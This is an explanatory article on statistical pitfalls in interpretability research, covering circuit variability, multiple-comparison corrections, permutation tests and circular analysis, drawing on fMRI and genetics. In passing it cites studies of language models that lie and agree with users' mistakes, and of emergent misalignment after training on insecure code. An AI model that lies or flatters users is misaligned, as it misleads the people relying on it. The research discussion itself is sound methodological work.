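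For indirect objects in that model, the circuits had only 3 to 12 connections, and each disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. They reproduce the behaviour so poorly that there is little reason to expect them to resemble one another. Their low overlap is a reason for caution about the search method, but it is weaker evidence about whether several good circuits exist.

Méloux and colleagues are careful to separate this instability from non-identifiability, which more prompts or better approximations would not cure.

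### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

Mahale's study, from August 2026, varies many choices at once. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic, and circuits could serve as evidence, so Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same statement.

The study searches for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and preregistered the options and decision rules before the main run. There were seven ways to score connections, 22 ways to replace ablated activations, two prompt formats and five samples of prompts:

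7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches

Each search could then use any of four faithfulness metrics and any of three thresholds to set the circuit's size, for a total of 18,480 specifications. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, or 52.3 percent, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 produced a circuit.

A fixed program summarised each circuit in a short statement of whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, based on how many components it touched. Two randomly chosen specifications gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time; the maximum with nine possible statements is about 89 percent. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed" (41.1 percent), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28.5 percent).

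The circuits themselves looked even more different, with a median overlap of only 4 percent between two circuits, but this is mostly a result of their differences in size. They ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, with a third at the bottom of this range and more than a quarter at the top. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of just 0.1 percent. Given the number of circuits of each size, about 47 percent of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4 percent, however well they agreed.

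Circuit size also explains much of the disagreement between statements. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the most common statement, while about three quarters of the sparse circuits led to one about late layers. Both statements could be true if the small circuit sits inside the large one, because part of a circuit can be concentrated in different layers from the whole. A regulator who received only one of the statements would still be misled.

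When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27.5 percent. Random circuits with the same sizes disagreed 42.3 percent of the time, so the searches did find something. When size was not held fixed, random circuits disagreed less than the real ones, at 67.7 percent against 73.2 percent. Large random circuits lowered the random figure because they touch every component in the model and so always produce the same statement.

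The averages of 27.5 and 42.3 percent combine very different cases:

| Connections | Disagreement among discovered circuits | Disagreement among random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The largest circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, never disagree with others of their size, but neither do random circuits, so this agreement means little. Excluding these sizes, disagreement between circuits of equal size is about 45 percent. Discovered circuits with up to 200 connections are more consistent than random ones. Those with 500 to 2,000 connections are less consistent, but random circuits of that size agree only because they touch nearly everything.

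No single choice accounts for the disagreement. If every analyst used the same faithfulness metric, 59.4 percent of pairs would still disagree on average. Fixing any other choice would leave at least 70 percent in disagreement. The sample of prompts made almost no difference, even though resampling considerably changed the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found. Mahale's statements are much coarser than a list of connections, so many small changes to a circuit leave its statement unchanged.

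The discarded specifications make the 73.2 percent figure harder to interpret. They produced no circuit, so nobody can say what they would have shown, and some metrics lost far more of them than others. Comprehensiveness, which measures what happens when the circuit is removed, lost 13 of its 3,960 specifications, while sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, lost 78 percent. As a result, 52 percent of the surviving specifications use comprehensiveness, instead of the planned 25 percent.

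The figure also gives every surviving specification equal weight, whereas analysts would favour some over others. Each option had appeared in a published implementation, but experts might not defend every combination of options. The study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had preregistered a smaller version on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper came out.

### Different circuits, possibly the same mechanism

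If several circuits are interchangeable parts of one mechanism, it may not matter much which one an analyst finds. Makou and colleagues argue for this view, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their task, the input is five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They kept the task the same but varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture.

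The study found circuits with ACDC, which removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output. It ran ACDC on three separate samples for every model and type of input, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits for the same word-frequency band overlapped by 38.5 percent on average, compared with 36.6 percent for circuits from different bands. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and someone who looked only at the circuits might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

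To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by the circuits for all five types of input, then added those specific to one band. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 1 point. The supposedly specific connections therefore helped almost equally with every band. They were also unstable, since only 1 to 2 percent appeared in all three samples.

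In the four larger models, connections that appeared for at least three of the five types of input were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. Using the same procedure, they found that the circuits differed in both structure and function.

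However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 percent accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7 percent accurate on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which seem to contain most of what the others need.

Mahale accepts that this is the strongest objection to the multiverse study and answers it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It measures how often two circuits are both right or both wrong on an example, after allowing for chance:

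kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3 percent of examples. Given their accuracies, they would have agreed on about 59.7 percent by chance, so kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, since they succeed and fail on unrelated examples.

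That conclusion depends on whether both circuits in a pair were tested on the same prompts, which Mahale doesn't report. Two circuits' results on different prompts would be unrelated even if the circuits were identical. With five samples of prompts, about four fifths of all pairs come from different samples. If Mahale scored each circuit on its own sample, an overall kappa of 0.015 would correspond to about 0.07 for pairs with the same sample, or perhaps 0.15 if the two prompt formats were also scored separately. Those values are still low, but they are about five to ten times the overall kappa.

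Many of the circuits also did the task badly. Average accuracy ranged from 51 percent to 95 percent, depending on size. If an answer counts as correct when the model prefers the right name to the other name in the sentence, 51 percent is about what guessing would produce, and there is no reason to expect circuits to agree when they perform at that level. Makou and colleagues' claim, by contrast, is about circuits that mostly work. In their four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy.

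Kappa can also be low for two circuits that are each right 95 percent of the time, because their few errors fall on different prompts. The circuits may still use the same mechanism, especially if the analyst replaced the missing activations in different ways, as in Mahale's specifications.

Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples, and they cite this as evidence that the circuits behave alike. But the circuits' average accuracies were 88 to 96 percent, and unrelated errors at those accuracies would produce agreement of roughly 79 to 92 percent. Their circuits would probably have a kappa near zero too, so neither the agreement figures nor Mahale's low kappa has much bearing on their case. Their experiment with added connections is much better evidence, and Mahale did not run a comparable one.

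The two studies also used different search methods. Mahale used edge attribution patching and related methods, as did Méloux and colleagues in their variance analysis. Makou and colleagues compared one of these methods with ACDC on the copying task, using circuits of the same size. In the four larger models, its circuits got 2 to 15 percent of answers right, while the ACDC circuits got 88 to 96 percent. Some of the disagreement Mahale found may therefore come from searches that return poor circuits. Someone could check this by repeating the multiverse analysis with ACDC, keeping only circuits that perform the task well, and testing whether connections from one circuit can replace those in another.

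Even that might not show which mechanism the network uses. In the network with two pathways, A alone and B alone each give the right answer on every input. Kappa is undefined for them because chance agreement is 100 percent. Either unit can replace the other without changing the network's ordinary behaviour, so we have to intervene on each to discover that the network uses both.

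## Corrections for many tests from neuroscience and genomics

Circuit researchers are still working out what makes a good test of a circuit. For the simpler problem of testing thousands of candidates at once, they can borrow methods that brain-imaging researchers and geneticists have used for decades.

### A salmon in a brain scanner

A typical functional MRI scan records a signal from each of about 130,000 small blocks of the brain, called voxels, and researchers usually run a separate test on each one. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then looked for voxels with a stronger signal during the photographs than during rest.

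In the salmon study, the researchers required p < 0.001, which is much stricter than 0.05, and ignored groups of fewer than three voxels. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity. When they repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for multiple tests, no voxels passed, even after they raised the permitted error rate from 5 to 25 percent.

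About eight voxels should pass by chance in 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001. Chance could still explain the 16 that passed, because false positives tend to occur in clumps. The software had smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels similar. Ignoring small groups of voxels therefore gives little protection. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels produced at least one false positive in pure noise almost every time.

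Corrections were already available in all the major software packages, but many researchers did not use them. Bennett and colleagues found that 74 percent of the relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests, but only nine of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had done so. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41 percent reported no formal correction.

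### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

Some corrections limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. Others limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive.

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, by dividing the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With ten tests, each needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. The probability that at least one of ten events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent.

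The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. For *m* tests, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank *k* a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Accept that result and every result ranked above it in the list.

Suppose the politeness researcher has tested ten latents:

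| Rank | p-value | Uncorrected (0.05) | Bonferroni (0.005) | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | Pass | Pass | 0.005 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.003 | Pass | Pass | 0.010 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.008 | Pass | Fail | 0.015 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.018 | Pass | Fail | 0.020 | Pass |
| 5 | 0.024 | Pass | Fail | 0.025 | Pass |
| 6 | 0.041 | Pass | Fail | 0.030 | Fail |
| 7 | 0.09 | Fail | Fail | 0.035 | Fail |
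| 8 | 0.22 | Fail | Fail | 0.040 | Fail |
| 9 | 0.51 | Fail | Fail | 0.045 | Fail |
| 10 | 0.83 | Fail | Fail | 0.050 | Fail |

Six latents pass without a correction, five under Benjamini–Hochberg and two under Bonferroni.

The limits come from an estimate of the share of accepted results that are false. If she accepts everything up to p = 0.024, and none of the ten latents has a real effect, she should expect 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false positives. She has accepted five results, so the estimated false share is 0.24/5, or 4.8 percent. Extending the list to 0.041 would raise it to 0.41/6, or 6.8 percent. Because the procedure accepts every result up to the highest rank that qualifies, a result can pass even if its p-value exceeds its own limit. If the fourth p-value had been 0.022 instead of 0.018, it would still have passed, because the fifth does.

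If there are no real effects, every positive result is false. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5 percent then means finding nothing 95 percent of the time, which is the same protection as Bonferroni. The procedures differ when there are many real effects, because Benjamini–Hochberg allows a few false positives in exchange for missing fewer real effects. This tradeoff is reasonable for a list of latents to investigate further, but less so if each result will become a separate claim.

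Holm's method is a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni with the same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here it also accepts two latents, since the third p-value, 0.008, is above 0.05/8 = 0.00625.

### Shuffling the labels and keeping the maximum

For a search through 73,728 latents, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.05/73,728, or about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷. The researcher could calculate a p-value that small from a formula, but the result may be badly wrong for latents that are nearly always zero. If she estimates it by shuffling labels instead, *B* shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(*B* + 1), so she would need about 1.5 million shuffles for each latent.

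The permutation test on the maximum statistic needs far fewer:

1. Calculate the correlation between each latent and the real labels, ignoring the sign.
2. Shuffle the labels among the sentences, leaving the activations alone.
3. Recalculate all 73,728 correlations and write down only the largest.
4. Repeat the last two steps *B* times.
5. For each latent, count how many of the *B* maxima are at least as large as its real correlation, add 1, and divide by *B* + 1.

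The resulting p-value already accounts for the whole search. If none of the latents has a real effect, the test produces a false positive only when the largest correlation passes the threshold, so she only needs to know the distribution of the largest correlation. With 199 shuffles, a latent is significant at 0.05 if at most nine of the shuffled maxima reach its correlation.

The test also adapts to correlated latents. For 300 sentences and independent, dense latents, it would require a correlation of about 0.28, the same as Bonferroni. If the latents came in groups of ten identical copies, the test's threshold would fall to about 0.26, while Bonferroni's would stay at 0.28. However, the statistic must be comparable across latents. If she used the raw difference in activation, a few latents with large activations would determine nearly all the maxima, and she could miss a reliable difference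 in a latent with smaller activations.

Repeating a search on shuffled labels can take little compute. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses linear probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark before. A probe's predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so each new set of labels requires only another multiplication. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop. Logistic probes have to be retrained after every shuffle.

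### When the software corrected but its assumptions were wrong

A correction for the number of tests doesn't help if the p-values, or the null distribution behind the correction, are wrong. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested three widely used fMRI packages by running 3 million analyses on scans of healthy people at rest. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task on an invented schedule, and also compared random groups of healthy people with one another. With a family-wise error rate of 5 percent, about one analysis in 20 should have found a significant effect.

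Tests on single voxels produced fewer false positives than the permitted 5 percent, but tests on clusters produced more. Cluster tests first select the voxels that pass an initial threshold, then check whether any group of neighbouring ones is larger than chance would produce. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) traces the excess to two false assumptions in the software. One was that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a normal curve, when in real scans it falls off more slowly. The other was that scans are equally smooth throughout the brain.

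The size of the problem is disputed. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replies that cluster tests fail only when the initial threshold is lenient, which was already well known. Eklund and colleagues agree that a lenient threshold of 0.01 is much worse than 0.001, but in one of their datasets all the packages had trouble with single-group tests even at 0.001. They estimate that at least 10 percent of 23,000 published fMRI studies used the lenient threshold. The 2016 paper had said that its results called some 40,000 studies into question, and many headlines took this to mean that all of fMRI was suspect. Nichols later clarified, according to Discover Magazine, that 40,000 was meant as the total number of fMRI studies.

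In 18,000 single-group analyses, lowering the permitted family-wise error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent removed less than a third of the false positives, when it should have removed four fifths.

Permutation tests do not need either assumption, and they worked well for comparing two groups. A single group has no labels to shuffle, so Eklund and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of people's results instead. This is valid only if the noise is symmetric, and in some datasets the error rate was too high. They reduced it to 5 percent in every dataset only by combining two-sided tests with software that removes artefacts such as those from breathing.

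### What geneticists do

A genome-wide association study tests a very large number of genetic variants for a link with a disease. Geneticists usually require p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. Many studies test several million variants, but neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so their tests aren't all independent. A million is a rough estimate of the number of independent tests among common variants in people of European ancestry. The threshold is the same whether a study measures half a million variants or ten million, so researchers can't relax it by testing fewer.

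Geneticists also expect an association to appear again in a second sample of people. The second study tests only the best candidates from the first, which screened everything. With ten candidates, as in the psoriasis follow-up described earlier, Bonferroni requires only p < 0.005 in the second sample. If the researchers report all ten, the new estimates are also free of the winner's curse.

Another habit is to check whether the test statistics are too large across the board. If a variant has no effect, its squared *z*-score (the estimate divided by its standard error, squared) has a median of about 0.455. Most variants have little to do with any one disease, so the median across all of them should be close to that. Geneticists calculate

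λ = (median squared *z*-score) / 0.455

and look for an explanation if it is well above 1. A common one is that the patients and the healthy controls differ in ancestry, which makes thousands of irrelevant variants differ between them. A method called genomic control divides every squared *z*-score by λ. This can be too harsh, since λ also exceeds 1 when a disease really does depend on thousands of variants with small effects.

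The politeness researcher could use the same check. Suppose her 300 sentences are 30 requests with ten paraphrases each, and the paraphrases of a request all have the same label and nearly the same activations. She effectively has 30 observations, so the correlation of a noise latent has a standard deviation of about 0.18 instead of 0.058, and λ is about 10. More than half of the noise latents would pass at 0.05, and more than 9,000 of the 73,728 would pass even with Bonferroni. Shuffling the labels sentence by sentence would also treat the paraphrases as independent, so she would have to shuffle whole requests, keeping the paraphrases together.

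*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* calls this error pseudoreplication and gives the example of someone who simulates a million data packets in a single run and reports a sample size of a million. For SAEs, the median is zero or undefined if most latents are inactive on every sentence, so she should calculate λ only for latents that are active reasonably often.

### Knockoffs

The tests so far take each latent separately. If one latent tracks politeness and another merely tends to be active at the same time, both can pass, and neither result is a statistical error. Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015 and geneticists now use, test whether a variable adds information beyond all the others. They do this by giving each variable a synthetic decoy:

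1. For each latent, generate a decoy without looking at the labels. The decoys must have the same joint distribution as the latents, so that swapping a latent with its decoy would make no statistical difference.
2. Fit one model that predicts the labels from all the latents and decoys together.
3. Give each latent a score *W*, the size of its weight in the model minus the size of its decoy's weight.
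4. Find the smallest cutoff *t* for which (1 + the number of latents with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (the number with *W* ≥ *t*) is at most the chosen false discovery rate, and keep the latents with *W* ≥ *t*.

A latent that adds nothing is interchangeable with its decoy, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance.

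*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applied this to the sentiment of film reviews in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It used 4,096 sentences and tested the 512 latents, out of 32,768, with the highest average activation. With a target false discovery rate of 10 percent, the cutoff was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. By the formula above, at most 11 latents can have scored below their decoys by at least that much.

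The guarantee depends on the decoys, which were drawn from a normal distribution. One of the top latents was active on only 5.2 percent of sentences, whereas a normally distributed decoy is non-zero on practically all of them. The two are not interchangeable, so the real false discovery rate could differ from 10 percent. The paper also reports only one random draw of the decoys, and another draw would probably select a somewhat different set of latents.

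The paper concludes that about 75 percent of the latents carry no relevant signal, which does not follow either. A latent can go unselected because the test lacked the power to detect it, or because another latent carries the same information. If two nearly identical latents both track sentiment, knockoffs may select neither.

### What has survived correction in language models

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for latents that behave differently when GPT-2 small gets the Mary-and-John task wrong. The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts. They compared all 24,576 latents of one SAE between failures and successes, and 146 were significant after Holm's correction. The strongest, which had an automatic label about cryptographic keys, had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes.

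Each prompt named one of eight objects, one of which was "the keys". GPT-2 got 42 of the 45 keys prompts wrong, compared with 19 of the other 255. The latent was responding to the word "keys". Disabling it did not help, as GPT-2 then got two of the 45 right instead of three. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the prompts with five random seeds, GPT-2 failed on 75 to 93 percent of the keys prompts across the seeds, but this latent ranked first with only one of them.

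The change in the top-ranked latent is less damaging than it sounds, since the top ten all had similar effect sizes and several may respond to the same prompts. The more serious problem is that the word "keys" accounts for most of the failures. The test comparing the keys prompts with the others gave a p-value of about 10⁻³², but it treated 45 prompts with the same object as independent. Those prompts are good evidence that GPT-2 has trouble with "the keys", but very little evidence about why. Any latent that detects the word would pass the correction, whatever its role in the model.

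*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used the maximum statistic. The largest difference in a latent's average activation between two sets of text was 31.55. In 200 shuffles of the labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. The latent the paper studies most closely had a difference of 11.87, also far above the usual range for shuffled labels, so these differences are not due to chance. Yet according to the paper's subtitle, such a latent's label may name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis", and a permutation test on activations can't show which it is.

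Guo and colleagues got a similar result on a larger scale. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately to each task, which left 50 latent–task pairs in GPT-2, 244 in Gemma-2-2B, 481 in Gemma-2-9B and 24 in Llama-3.1-8B. The intervention effects for these pairs were typically a few percent of what the associations predicted.

Researchers can also apply corrections to interventions. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) claims that language models use a shared circuit when they lie and when they agree with a user's mistake. It tested the circuit in six models with three kinds of intervention, and 14 of the 18 tests remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The paper attributes the four non-significant results to technical causes, such as a behaviour that was already at its maximum. These tests are stronger evidence than a list of correlated latents because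 each one changes the model and measures the result. The correction covers these 18 tests but not the search that led to the circuit.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) accounts for the search by repeating the whole selection procedure on every shuffled dataset. It reports p = 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 shuffles. The plan was to apply Holm's correction to several such tests, but only one was testable, so no correction was needed.

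Several studies report the smallest p-value that their number of shuffles allows. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), all five sets of representations reached 1/201, the minimum for 200 shuffles. Such a p-value shows that the labels matter but not how much, so it can't be used to rank the five sets.

### Which tests to count

Every correction requires a list of tests, but nobody has a rule for deciding which tests belong on it. The politeness researcher could count the latents in one layer, in all twelve layers, or in every SAE she has tried, and she could add the tests she ran last month for other concepts.

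The choice can change the result. Suppose she adds ten latents from another layer to the ten in the table, and all the new p-values are above 0.1. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits halve, so only two latents pass instead of five, and Bonferroni now accepts only one. If she instead adds 20 latents that are certain to pass, such as detectors for the word "please", the limit for p = 0.041 rises to 0.043 and a sixth latent from the original table passes. So a researcher can make Benjamini–Hochberg more lenient by including easy tests.

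*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) provides an example of such a correction. It found that the four attention heads that mattered most when ablated were all among the 38 heads, out of 192, with the highest scores for copying text (p = 0.0013). The p-value rose to 0.0133 after the paper corrected for having chosen among three kinds of score and three cutoffs (the top 30, 38 or 50 heads). Reporting both values is good practice, but the correction did not include a cutoff of 20, at which only two of the four heads qualified and the uncorrected p-value was 0.055. Readers have to decide whether it should have been included.

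Geneticists avoid much of this argument because everyone studies the same genome. By contrast, each new SAE has a new dictionary, whose size its developer chooses. A correction also can't account for a researcher's forking paths, the analyses she would have run on different data. If a program makes all the choices, she can rerun it on shuffled labels, but she can't test her own judgement this way because she would know that the labels were shuffled.

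### Dependent tests and very large samples

Bonferroni is valid for dependent tests but can be much too strict. The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers every kind of dependence, but it divides all the limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which makes them about 11.8 times stricter for 73,728 latents.

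The false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical repetitions of the study, and when latents are correlated, the proportion of false positives in a single list can be far from that average. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* suggests that researchers can report that at most 10 percent of its 129 selected latents are false positives. The method does not guarantee this for any single list, even if its assumptions hold.

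Language-model researchers often have the opposite problem from the salmon study, because they can collect so much data that almost everything is significant. With a million independent sentences, a correlation of 0.005 passes the Bonferroni threshold for 73,728 latents. If the true correlations with politeness have a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier example, about 64,000 latents would pass. Nearly all would be true positives, in that their correlations are not exactly zero, but the typical one would explain less than 0.1% of the variance. The researcher would do better to decide what size of effect matters, such as a correlation of 0.1, and test whether each latent's correlation exceeds it.

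A small effect can be very consistent without a huge sample. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the first step of training on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure version pushed the model harder towards harmful answers on unrelated questions. Nadaf treated each group of related prompts as one observation to avoid pseudoreplication, and the p-value across 75 groups was 0.0001, the lowest the test could give. But the two sets of values overlapped almost completely. A random value from the insecure condition would exceed one from the other condition only about 54 percent of the time. After training, the models' answers did not show the expected difference. Nadaf describes the effect as consistent rather than large, which a corrected p-value alone would not have shown.

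### Multilevel models instead of corrections

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, argue that researchers should usually not correct p-values. They think hardly any effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about wrongly rejecting zero than about getting an effect's sign wrong or greatly overestimating its size. A Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence before calling an estimate significant, but it doesn't shrink an estimate that is too large.

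They recommend putting all the effects into one multilevel model. Such a model treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. In the simplest version, each estimate becomes

overall mean + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (measured effect − overall mean)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The model pulls every estimate towards the mean, and it pulls harder when the measurements are noisy compared with the real differences.

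In the earlier winner's curse example with 300 sentences, the fraction is about 0.21, so the model reduces the highest measured correlation from 0.28 to about 0.06, which removes the bias. The 95 percent interval for that latent runs from about 0.01 to 0.11. A latent's interval excludes zero if its measured correlation is above about 0.25, compared with a threshold of 0.11 for an uncorrected test and 0.28 for Bonferroni. If all the latents were noise, the measured correlations would vary no more than the noise predicts, so the model would estimate τ as close to zero and pull every estimate almost to zero. The correction is therefore stronger when there is little to find, and it doesn't require the number of tests as an input.

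This suits latents in some ways, since there are enough of them to estimate the distribution. The model also estimates the size of each effect, which a researcher needs when the sample is large. But the simplest version assumes that the true effects are normally distributed, and those of latents may not be. If nearly all latents have nothing to do with politeness and a handful track it closely, the model will attribute most of the handful's correlation to chance and shrink their estimates too far. A latent with a true correlation of 0.6 would get an estimate of about 0.13. A distribution with heavier tails, or one with separate parts for negligible and substantial effects, would avoid this, but the researcher has to choose the distribution, and the results for the most interesting latents will depend on her choice.

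The approach also partly addresses forking paths. The researcher could include every layer and both kinds of text in the statistical model, rather than picking layer 7 and the emails, and estimate how the effect varies among them. For the choices included in the model, she would no longer need to guess which analyses she might have run on other data. Her choice between sorting accuracy and the effect of ablation is harder to include, because these measure different things on different scales.

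## Keeping exploration apart from confirmation

Correcting for multiple tests can help the politeness researcher decide which latents are worth studying, but it doesn't give her a reliable estimate of how strongly they respond to politeness if she measures them on the same sentences she used to choose them. Brain-imaging researchers argued at length about this error in 2009.

### Circular analysis

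Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, began with results that looked too good. One study of 13 people, for instance, reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in a brain region and distress at being rejected in a game. Measurement error limits how high such correlations should be:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

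Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. Vul and colleagues put it at no more than about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for brain scans. Even a perfect relationship between personality and brain activity should therefore produce a correlation of only about 0.75, but many published correlations were higher.

They asked how the correlations in 55 papers had been calculated, and got replies for 53. In 28 of the papers, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the behavioural measure, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. This is circular analysis, also called double dipping.

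Vul and colleagues repeated the procedure on pure noise, with ten simulated people and 10,000 voxels. At their threshold, between 50 and 100 voxels should pass by chance, each with a correlation above 0.7. The selected voxels all happen to resemble the behavioural measure but have little else in common, so averaging them cancels most of their other variation. The average then correlates almost perfectly with behaviour, and a scatter plot of it looks convincing.

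Circular analysis can also create a false difference between groups. In a study of jealousy, activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while activity in another correlated at −0.07 in men and 0.88 in women. The researchers had picked the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so selection inflated only one correlation in each pair. Someone who picks latents for their response to polite English and then reports that they respond less to polite French makes the same mistake.

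Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They do not think all of these papers reached wrong conclusions, since the distortion may often be small or affect only a side result.

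Splitting data into training and test sets after choosing what to analyze can leave a very large bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used brain activity to predict which of two tasks a person was doing and what kind of object the person was looking at. They chose voxels using all the data, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It was more than 90 percent accurate for both, and equally accurate on random numbers. When they chose voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy also fell to chance for the task, but only to about 75 percent for the kind of object, which was still significant.

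The paper by Vul and colleagues drew several replies. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, defended searching the whole brain as a valid way to find regions. They accepted that the reported correlations were too high, though perhaps by less than Vul and colleagues feared. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 16 people, a correlation must reach 0.74 to have p < 0.001, so any correlation that passes will look very large. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the argument overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods of inference. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI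 Studies”*, pointed out that the problem was ordinary selection bias, which is neither new nor unique to brain imaging.

Much of this disagreement was about whether the studies had tried to find an effect or to measure one. A properly corrected search can show that activity in a region correlates with jealousy, but the correlation measured in the selected voxels will still be too high. Vul and Nichols later co-wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues) with three other researchers. All five agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, but they disagreed about whether papers should ever print them.

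### The same error with latents and attention heads

Suppose all 73,728 latents are noise, as in the earlier example, and the researcher labels 300 sentences by tossing a coin. About 74 latents will have p < 0.001, each with a correlation with the labels of around 0.21 in absolute value. If she flips the signs of the negatively correlated latents and averages all 74, the average will have a correlation of about 0.87 with the labels.

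She might then try to validate this by splitting her sentences in half, choosing the signs on one half and using the average to sort the other. The average would sort about 96 percent of the second half correctly, although the labels are coin tosses, because she had already used those sentences to pick the latents. If she had split the sentences first and picked latents using only one half, accuracy on the other half would have been about 50 percent, because chance patterns in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

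If a researcher ablates every attention head on 50 prompts and picks the one whose removal lowers performance the most, she should measure the drop again on different prompts before reporting it.

Correcting the selection step for multiple comparisons does not make a later circular test valid. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests, and then tested for a difference between A and B. That test was significant at 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, although there was no true difference. Choosing latents that respond more strongly to polite emails than to blunt forum posts has a similar effect, since these latents will tend to appear more responsive to polite emails than to polite forum posts.

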